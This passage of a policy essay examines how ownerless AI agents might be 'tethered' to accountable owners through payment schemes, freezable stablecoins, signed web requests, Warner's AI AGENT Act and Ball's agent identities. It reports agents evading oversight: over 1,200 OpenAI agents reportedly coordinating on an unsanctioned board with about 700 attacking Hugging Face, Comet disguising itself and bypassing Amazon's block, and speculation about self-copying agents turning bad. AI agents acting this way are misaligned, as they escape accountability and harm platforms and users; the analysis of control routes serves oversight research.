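A transaction on Ethereum takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its records about every 12 seconds. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks, and 12 of them assembled 79% of the blocks in the New York Fed study. If all 12 had left out Tornado Cash transactions, they could have made the program very hard to use.

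For the first year, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. After the trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped. From then until the study ended in December, Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the 12 firms.

That was enough to keep the program working. If only one block in 9.4 can include a transaction, the average wait is about 113 seconds. If Titan had also refused and the remaining willing builders had made 1% of blocks, the wait would have been about 20 minutes, still a minor obstacle for someone hiding stolen money. Brownworth and colleagues call the arrangement fragile because so much depended on one firm. They are right that another refusal could have made a large difference, but anyone may become a builder, and a new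 one could have taken Titan's place.

The network also picks a proposer for each block, who chooses among the blocks that builders offer. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, summarises a study of how proposers behaved. In the full study, the two largest proposers, which proposed 40% of blocks, regularly accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions, while a group of others never did. Proposers can't see what is in a block when they choose it, but they could avoid these transactions by accepting blocks only from builders or intermediaries known to leave them out.

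Brownworth and colleagues conclude that those who kept processing Tornado Cash transactions did so for philosophical reasons. Blocks containing these transactions had priority fees up to 23% lower, so nobody seems to have been paying extra to get them through. This doesn't quite rule out money as a motive, because a builder with spare room in a block earns a little more by adding any paying transaction, and continuing to treat Tornado Cash transactions like any others costs nothing.

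In the study, cooperation was strongest among users, weaker among builders and weakest among proposers. A tether requirement would probably likewise work best on companies that deal directly with an agent's operator and worst on those that only pass its payments along. The change after the 2023 ruling also suggests that companies are more willing to refuse customers when they are sure the law requires it.

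### Where the comparison with agents fails

Tornado Cash could lose 72% of its transactions and keep running because it has no bills to pay. An agent has to keep buying computing, and often access to a model as well. If the blog-writing agent that earned about $200 in a week cost $168 a week to run, a 72% cut in its income would leave it earning $56 and losing $112 a week, and $1,000 of savings would last about nine weeks. The company that rents an agent its server can also stop it directly by refusing its money.

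This pressure is much weaker on an agent that is cheap to run. Electricity for the small model on a home computer costs $32 a month, or about $7.40 a week, so $56 would more than cover it. If the operator pays the household bills, the agent needs no income.

An agent also has an advantage over the pools because it can change. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that advances in cryptography had made a method used by Tornado Cash insecure, and advised users to withdraw their money. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak, urges Tornado Cash users* (Abrams, 2026) reports that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. But nobody can repair the pools, because the developers gave up the power to change them. By the next day users had taken out $28.5 million, about 6% of the total. An agent in the same position could install an update, and one that lost a supplier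 could look for another.

The 72% drop is also a drop in transactions, and harm may have fallen by less. The people who sued had lawful uses and a reputation to protect, and users like them were probably the first to leave. Thieves had less reason to stop. But when lawful users left Tornado Cash, the thieves had fewer people to hide among. Ownerless agents don't depend on one another in this way. If half of them disappeared, the rest might have less competition for work.

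### Agents that pay by card

Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes for agents in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. In both schemes, a cardholder links a card to an agent and confirms their identity. The network then issues a token, a substitute card number for that agent to use, and the cardholder can set limits on what it may buy. When the agent pays, the bank can see that an agent is making the purchase and which cardholder approved it. Mastercard also requires agents to register before using its scheme.

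A bank has to identify its customers before it issues a card, so every agent that pays by card has an accountable person or company behind it. Anyone who wants to release an agent without an owner would have to leave their own card, or someone else's, attached to it.

Actual use was small at first. Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents. Mastercard opened its scheme to American cardholders that autumn, but the number of people with access is weak evidence of how many used it.

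The schemes do less about forgetting. A card's expiry date could act as a tether, but the networks have spent years making sure it doesn't interrupt payments. When a bank issues a replacement card, the networks can automatically update the details that shops and subscription services hold. This helps people keep their newspaper subscriptions, but it also lets an agent keep spending long after its owner has forgotten about it. A monthly spending limit would restrict how much the owner loses each month, but the losses would continue.

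The card networks issue the tokens, so they could turn these schemes into tethers fairly easily. Each token could expire after 90 days unless the cardholder approved the agent again on their phone. India's central bank has had a similar rule for ordinary subscriptions since October 2021. Banks must warn customers a day before each recurring card charge and get fresh approval for larger ones. Many subscriptions failed when the rule came in because banks and merchants weren't ready. The same would probably happen to agents, so a network would need to give operators plenty of notice.

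### AP2 and x402

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for proving that a person authorised a purchase. It can work with cards, bank transfers or digital currencies. The proof is a mandate, a digital document the user signs with a cryptographic key. If the user is present, they sign for the exact basket and price. Otherwise, they sign in advance for a type of purchase, such as two concert tickets under a certain price, and the agent may buy when it finds a match.

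In the version of AP2 that Google published, a mandate signed in advance has an expiry date, which is the kind of tether *Agent Authenticator* proposes. A mandate to buy concert tickets might last a week, but a ten-year mandate to pay for computing would do almost nothing to stop an agent whose owner has forgotten it. The tether also fails if the owner gives the agent the signing key, because the agent can then sign its own mandates.

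More than 60 companies backed AP2 when Google announced it. Their backing is a sign of interest from the payments industry, but it doesn't show how many purchases agents have made with AP2.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 to let software pay for things without opening an account. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved for payments but hardly anyone used. An agent requests data from a website, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, and repeats the request with the payment attached. A payment service checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, and the site sends the data. The whole process can take a few seconds.

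No one has to be accountable for an x402 payment. The seller learns the paying wallet's address, but the wallet may belong to a well-known company or to nobody who can be found. Sellers could also ask for identification, but much of x402's appeal is that they don't have to. An agent's permission to pay also doesn't expire, so it can keep paying until its wallet is empty, much like the blockchain agents that keep running after their owners are gone.

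Coinbase reported in December 2025 that x402 had handled more than 100 million payments. Most were tiny. In March 2026 the data company Artemis counted about 131,000 payments a day, worth about $28,000, or an average of 21 cents each, and much of that seems to have been testing. Even if it had all been real spending by agents, $28,000 a day would have kept fewer than 1,200 agents running around the clock at a dollar an hour each.

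| Scheme | Must an accountable person stand behind the agent? | Does permission end if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | Yes, a cardholder whom a bank has identified | Not reliably, because card details can update automatically |
| AP2 | Yes, whoever signs the mandate | Yes, on the mandate's expiry date |
| x402 | No | No, only when the money runs out |

An operator who refuses a tether will therefore prefer x402, or a plain transfer of cryptocurrency, to the other two. This limits what the agent can buy, because far more businesses accept cards. But the agent can still buy the two things it needs most, since Qu and colleagues note that some services already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and others sell computing.

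### Which money a company can freeze

Whether anybody can stop an agent from spending what it already has depends on the form of the money:

| What the agent holds | Who can freeze it |
|---|---|
| A bank balance or card | The bank, and for cards also the network |
| A balance at a cryptocurrency exchange | The exchange |
| USDC or USDT in its own wallet | Circle or Tether |
| Ether or bitcoin in its own wallet | No company |

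Circle and Tether can freeze money in a wallet they don't control because each runs the smart contract that records who owns its currency. The contract includes a list of blocked addresses, which can't send or receive the currency. The GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, requires companies that issue digital dollars under it to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze them. Most x402 payments use Circle's currency, so Circle could freeze the money even though no bank is involved.

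Ether and bitcoin have no issuer and no such list. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet on the blockchain itself, since whoever has the key can sign a payment. But a hosting company can still decline payment from a particular address, and an exchange can refuse to turn its ether into dollars. Many companies did refuse after the Tornado Cash sanctions, but as with the builders, the agent needs only one company that will accept its money.

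Freezing is a form of revocation, so it may work against an agent that steals, but it won't help with a forgotten agent that spends a few dollars a day on data nobody reads.

An issuer could build a tether into a currency by listing approved addresses instead of blocked ones. Some digital assets already work this way, such as BlackRock's tokenised money-market fund, whose shares move only between investors the fund has approved. If each approval lapsed after a year unless an identified person renewed it, an agent without an owner would eventually be unable to spend its money. But an ordinary digital dollar with this rule would require all users to identify themselves, including people like the donor to Ukraine, and those who objected could switch to a currency without the rule. The idea seems more practical for wallets that companies sell specifically for agents.

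Companies would also have to decide how to treat people who had received an agent's money. Soon after the 2022 sanctions, somebody used Tornado Cash to send small amounts of ether to the public addresses of celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. The recipients couldn't refuse the payments, and Willett notes that people could become liable for such transfers without knowing about them. If exchanges blocked every wallet that an ownerless agent had paid, anyone with such an agent could get a rival's wallet blocked for a few cents. Refusing only payments that come from the agent's own wallet would avoid most of this problem, but it would also let the agent's suppliers keep what they had earned from it.

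## Websites: signed agents and the AI AGENT Act

An agent that can pay its bills still needs access to other people's websites for most kinds of work, whether to post on a forum, order from a shop or find jobs on a freelance platform. The people who run these sites can set conditions for entry. To admit only tethered agents, a site would have to recognise that a visitor is an agent and then confirm that an accountable owner is keeping it authorised. Engineers have a good way to recognise agents that are willing to identify themselves, but they have made much less progress on confirming the owner's authorisation.

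Sites have traditionally relied on two clues to identify a visiting program: the user-agent string, a line of text that names the program, and the numerical internet address its request comes from. Any program can copy another's user-agent string. Addresses are harder to fake, but an agent on a rented server uses the cloud company's address, which reveals little about who is renting the server.

### How Web Bot Auth works

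Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets automated visitors sign their requests. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks and unwanted bots, and Sandor Major of Google are writing it in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a procedure with five steps:

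1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting, the web address of the public key, and the times when the signature starts and expires.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
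4. The site checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid", or "unverified" if the site couldn't obtain the key.
5. The site applies its own rules. It can admit the agent, limit how many requests it makes, or refuse it. It can also respond to an unsigned request by asking for a signature.

Many sites would leave the checking to a company that already handles their traffic. Akamai, one such company, verifies signatures for its customers, who can allow, challenge, delay or block each verified bot.

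### What a signature shows about the owner

A valid signature proves that somebody signed the request with the private key that matches a public key at a particular web address. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. The signature mainly lets a site recognise a returning visitor. An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at a new one, which the protocol isn't designed to prevent.

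The key normally belongs to the provider, not to the person using the agent. A site can therefore tell that a request came from, say, OpenAI's agent, but can't tell which of OpenAI's customers sent it. This is partly deliberate, because a key tied to one person would let websites track that person. But it means that a site sees the same thing in several very different cases:

| Visitor | What the site can verify |
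|---|---|
| A provider's agent whose owner is watching | The provider's signature |
| The same provider's agent, forgotten by its owner | The provider's signature |
| An agent released on purpose with its own key | The agent's web address |
| An agent released on purpose that doesn't sign | Nothing |
| A person using an ordinary browser | Nothing |

The third row requires only a domain name and a little setup. A domain can be registered for up to ten years at a time, so the operator or the agent might not have to renew it for a decade.

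A provider could turn its signatures into a tether without changing the protocol by signing only for agents whose owners had renewed their permission within, say, the past 90 days. A forgotten agent would then lose access to every site that required a signature. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, so the agent would lose access within a day of the permission lapsing. Deochake's heartbeats work in 40 seconds, but a day is quick enough for an agent that has been unattended for months.

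Sites would need to know which providers followed such a rule. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, describes a card on which an agent's provider can publish its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to make requests. The format is extensible, so engineers could add a field for the provider's renewal rule. But providers would fill in their own cards, so a site would have good reason to want an independent auditor to check them.

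### Who signs and who checks

Few agents identified themselves well at the end of 2025. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. Six used Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local internet addresses, which made them look like ordinary people. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

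All 30 were well-known products with identifiable makers, most of whom had a reputation to protect. Agents with anonymous operators are unlikely to do better. Some makers also had an understandable reason not to identify their agents, because many sites block anything that looks automated.

Adoption has grown since then, but there seem to be no reliable figures for how many sites check signatures or what share of agents' requests carry one. The explainer *web-bot-auth*, from March 2026, reports that Google was experimenting with signatures and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel could verify them. The working group had planned to send its main specifications for approval by the end of April, but on 1 September the protocol was still in its first working-group draft, by Meunier and Major.

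specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* advises site owners to treat the system as optional for now. It expects most sites to get signature checks through the network that delivers their pages, without writing any code. That could help small sites a great deal, because a few companies dominate the business of blocking bots. Zyte, a web-scraping company, attributes 75.9% of the bot-blocking services it detected to Cloudflare, 9.1% to Imperva and 7.7% to Akamai, or 92.7% to the three together. If those three companies required a tether by default, they could bring in a very large number of sites at once. They would also be deciding who may use much of the web, which is a lot of power for three companies. And the percentages leave out sites with no detectable bot-blocking service, where an agent without a tether would meet no check at all.

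### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to refuse

Recognising an agent helps enforce a tether only if the site may turn the agent away. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is testing that right. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and sued in November 2025. It alleged that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that after Amazon put up a technical barrier in August, Perplexity released an update to get past it within a day.

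Perplexity replied that an assistant acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its ads. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that the assistant had entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court suspended her order about a week later.

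In 2016 the same appeals court ruled in Facebook v. Power Ventures that users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay out. If the court applies that reasoning to Comet, a site will be able to refuse any agent it has warned off, tethered or not, even if the agent's owner is sitting at the keyboard.

A win for Perplexity might not help ownerless agents much. Its best argument is that each Comet assistant acts for a customer who is entitled to be on the site, and an ownerless agent has no such customer. The case also shows how much a site's legal rights depend on having somebody to sue. Amazon's technical barrier apparently lasted a day. Its lawsuit went further because Perplexity is a company with an address, whereas someone who releases an agent anonymously may never receive a summons.

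### Registration under the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed requiring large platforms to admit some agents. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from 29 June, would let users appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and manage their accounts on any platform with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) presents this mainly as a way to stop dominant platforms from shutting out rival agents. Amazon would have to admit an assistant like Comet's if the assistant's provider met the conditions.

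One condition is that the provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before its agents can use a platform's special interface. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they comply, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. A person who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider and would have to register.

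The FTC would also have 180 days after the law passed to write rules ensuring that platforms can verify that a request comes on behalf of a user, and that users can easily revoke an agent's permission and quickly notify the platform. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would choose or develop technical standards for this, including limited-scope credentials and real-time revocation.

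CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the draft as requiring providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The bill's text is less explicit, but an agent acting for a user works through that user's account, so the platform would at least know whose account it was. That link would be much weaker if the user had opened a free account under a made-up name.

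Revocation is the only tether the draft requires, and it is the kind that works worst when users neglect their agents. A custodial agent's permission must be limited in scope and revocable, but it doesn't have to expire. If a user appoints a shopping agent and then forgets it or dies, the agent can lawfully keep reordering coffee until somebody revokes its permission. The FTC could probably fix this in its rules by making each appointment lapse after a set period, such as a year, unless the user renews it. Adding that requirement to the bill would be safer, since the current text doesn't oblige the FTC to make appointments expire.

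### A reward for registering

The draft encourages registration mostly by making registered agents hard to turn away. A platform that refuses a registered agent on security grounds must report the refusal to the FTC, explain it to the provider and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can also appeal. If the provider hasn't registered, the platform may simply refuse its agents.

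A large platform may also let unregistered agents in. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* states that only registered agents will be able to access large platforms, but the draft provides only that a platform "may" deny the others. CyberScoop notes that the FTC could strike a provider off its list but couldn't bar platforms from dealing with it. The draft places no duties on sites with fewer than 50 million American users, which may well include GitHub, where MJ Rathbun's owner couldn't be found.

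An agent released without an owner would mostly fall outside the proposed law. The law defines a custodial user agent as one that a user has "expressly authorized", and nobody has authorised an ownerless agent to act for them. The duties to keep records, protect data and avoid harm therefore wouldn't apply to it. The only consequence would be that it doesn't get guaranteed access, which it doesn't have now either.

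The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also points out that the bill provides for agents that use a separate access route built for them, but doesn't deal with an agent that controls a person's browser and uses the site as that person would. Comet works roughly this way. A provider that disliked the conditions could have its agents keep using the ordinary site and accept the risk that the platform's own rules forbid this.

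Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July as part of a larger package (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it keeps the main features of the June draft, including registration before access and the FTC's power to deregister. The bill, now S. 5051, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and seems to have gone no further. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked a separate AI safety bill of Warner's.

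Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he announced the bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the testing organisation METR later found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. The bill would have done little to stop them, because registration applies to agents that ask for access and these agents exploited security flaws instead.

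### Is the technology ready?

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that nobody yet has the technology to govern agents as the June draft requires. Goodman says this would take reliable records of what an agent did and why, a switch that lets a user withdraw consent, and privacy and security controls better than today's best. An agent's own account of its reasoning isn't dependable enough to serve as a record. When several agents work together, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible.

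This is a strong objection to the draft's broader duties, such as the duty to act in the user's interest. A regulator can't easily check that an agent did so without knowing why it chose one hotel over another. The objection is weaker against the tether, because a platform can refuse an agent's next request without knowing why the agent acts as it does. Websites have let users disconnect outside apps for years.

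Even so, the draft asks NIST to arrange real-time revocation, and Web Bot Auth has no revocation. If a provider removes a key from its public list, each site keeps accepting that key until the site's saved copy of the list expires. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a copy lasts 24 hours. Removing a key would also cut off every agent that signs with it, so a user who wanted to stop a single agent would need another mechanism. Revocation may also come too late for an order the agent has already placed, as in Zhu and Wang's experiments.

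Goodman doesn't think the missing technology is fatal, because laws can push engineers to develop what the laws require. She also worries that the registration scheme may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is, since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A politically motivated FTC could deregister a provider it disliked, and that provider's agents would lose their guaranteed access to every large platform.

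### Dean Ball's identities for agents

Warner's bill makes no provision for agents without owners, but Dean Ball wants to bring them into the system. In Hyperdimensional, he proposes persistent identifiers for agents, somewhat like the Social Security number an American child receives and keeps for life. People would need identifiers too, so that sites could connect agents to them.

An agent acting for a person would carry an identity tied to that person, often as a requirement, and everyone it dealt with could see that it had an owner. An agent with no owner would have its own identity, and companies could blacklist it and freeze its assets if it committed crimes. Law-abiding agents without owners could work and trade, but Ball would generally make it hard for them to act in the physical world, for example by barring them from buying houses or operating bulldozers.

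Ball leaves open whether an identity should belong to a single agent or to every agent built on the same model. With model-wide identities, crimes by some agents could get all the ownerless agents on that model blacklisted. Ball expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies soon, and thinks this threat would give them a reason to align their successors well. But anyone who wanted to shut out a rival's model could release a few criminal agents that ran on it. Ball suggests that the threshold for blacklisting would need to be much higher than one offence, which would make such sabotage harder but not prevent it.

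The scheme conflicts with a strict tether. A site that requires an accountable owner would refuse every ownerless agent, including one that had worked honestly for years. Ball objects, based on the comparison with drug prohibition, that a ban could produce more crime than a system that admitted lawful agents and shut out the rest.

Whether a ban on ownerless agents reduces the number of criminal ones depends on how many agents keep operating despite it. If 1,000 ownerless agents would operate legally without a ban, and one in ten would be criminal, there would be 100 criminal agents. If eight in ten would be criminal under a ban, fewer than 125 agents would have to remain for that number to fall. These numbers are invented, and Ball admits being highly uncertain about how many agents there will be and how much crime they will commit.

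### The case for a ban

One can reasonably argue that fewer than one in eight would survive. Legal income pays for more computing, and an agent that can copy itself could spend the surplus on more copies, so admitting lawful agents might greatly increase their number. An agent that behaves well while it is poor may stop doing so once it has thousands of copies. Refusing the income early would be much easier than trying to remove the copies later.

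Drug prohibition is also an imperfect comparison. Drug dealers survive a ban because their customers want drugs and have few legal substitutes. A customer who wants a website built doesn't need an ownerless agent, since an owned one can do the same work. Few customers would therefore take a legal risk to hire an ownerless agent under a ban. Ball's comparison is stronger for agents that turn to theft or blackmail, which don't need willing customers.

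A legal identity for ownerless agents could also encourage people to create them. If an agent can work legally with nobody answerable for it, an operator who expects complaints has a reason to declare that the agent has no owner. Ball believes that deliberately releasing such agents may one day be a crime, and a law could punish the release while still letting the agent work. Such a law would be awkward to enforce, because the state would be permitting the work of an agent that was released illegally, and the offender might still be collecting some of the profits.

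Others object to such agents regardless of the economics. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and that developers should build systems that keep some human control. One reader of Ball's essay was angry at the claim that nothing could have prevented self-sovereign agents, and saw it as an excuse for the companies building them.

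Lawmakers could also hold those companies responsible. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called for a law making technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This would give some victims someone to sue even when the operator had vanished. It would work best for hosted models, whose makers can cut off a dangerous customer. The maker of an open-weight model can't do that, and if the maker is in China, an American court may have trouble making it pay damages.

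### Visitors who do not sign

Each of these schemes has to deal with agents that show no identity. Meunier and Major stress that the absence of a signature doesn't show what kind of visitor a site has. The visitor may be a person, an honest program that doesn't use the protocol, or an agent pretending to be a person. A site that refused all unsigned requests would lose nearly all its human visitors.

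Sites can look for suspicious behaviour instead, but they may flag many people by mistake. Suppose a site receives a million visits from people and 10,000 from unsigned agents each month. If its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it will flag 9,500 visits by agents and 10,000 by people, so more than half of the flagged visits will be human. Picture puzzles that ask visitors to find traffic lights no longer reliably distinguish people from software, because researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that their software could solve every puzzle that a common version of the test gave it.

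A site could require everyone to prove their identity. That would expose an agent with no person behind it, but it would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a crime at work or someone hiding from a violent partner. People without a passport or a recent phone might be locked out. A database that links real names to everything people read and write would also be a tempting target for hackers and some governments.

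Ball shares this concern and thinks a society without anonymous speech doesn't have real freedom of expression. Under Ball's scheme, people could still have anonymous social media accounts, and a site could confirm that a person had created an account without learning which person. Steven Adler and colleagues described a way to do this in a 2024 paper on personhood credentials. A trusted body checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a credential, which they can use on many sites without revealing their name or letting the sites compare records.

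A credential like this shows that a person is involved, but an agent could use one that its holder had lent or sold. Issuing only one per person would limit the damage, because a site could block a misused credential without knowing whose it was. If the credential also expired and had to be renewed in person, it would tether the agent to its owner while preserving the owner's anonymity. This would eventually stop a dead owner's agent, but not the agent of an owner willing to keep renewing the credential.

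Engineers are also exploring privacy for bots. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a July draft, says it has not yet had significant security analysis. It cites estimates that bots make up about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and more than half of the traffic that Cloudflare sees. Those figures include search engines and other ordinary crawlers, so they don't show how much traffic comes from agents, or from agents without owners. They explain why sites want to tell bots apart, whether or not anyone requires agents to have a tether.

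How much a website's refusal hinders an agent depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that sells goods loses a great deal if Amazon turns it away, but one that publishes abuse needs only one site that will carry it. A small volunteer-run forum may have neither the software to check signatures nor much reason to install it. Strict checks are therefore easiest to justify where an agent could do serious damage and where sites already ask people to identify themselves, as banks do. On an open forum, the same checks would inconvenience human visitors more and stop fewer agents, since the agents could post elsewhere.
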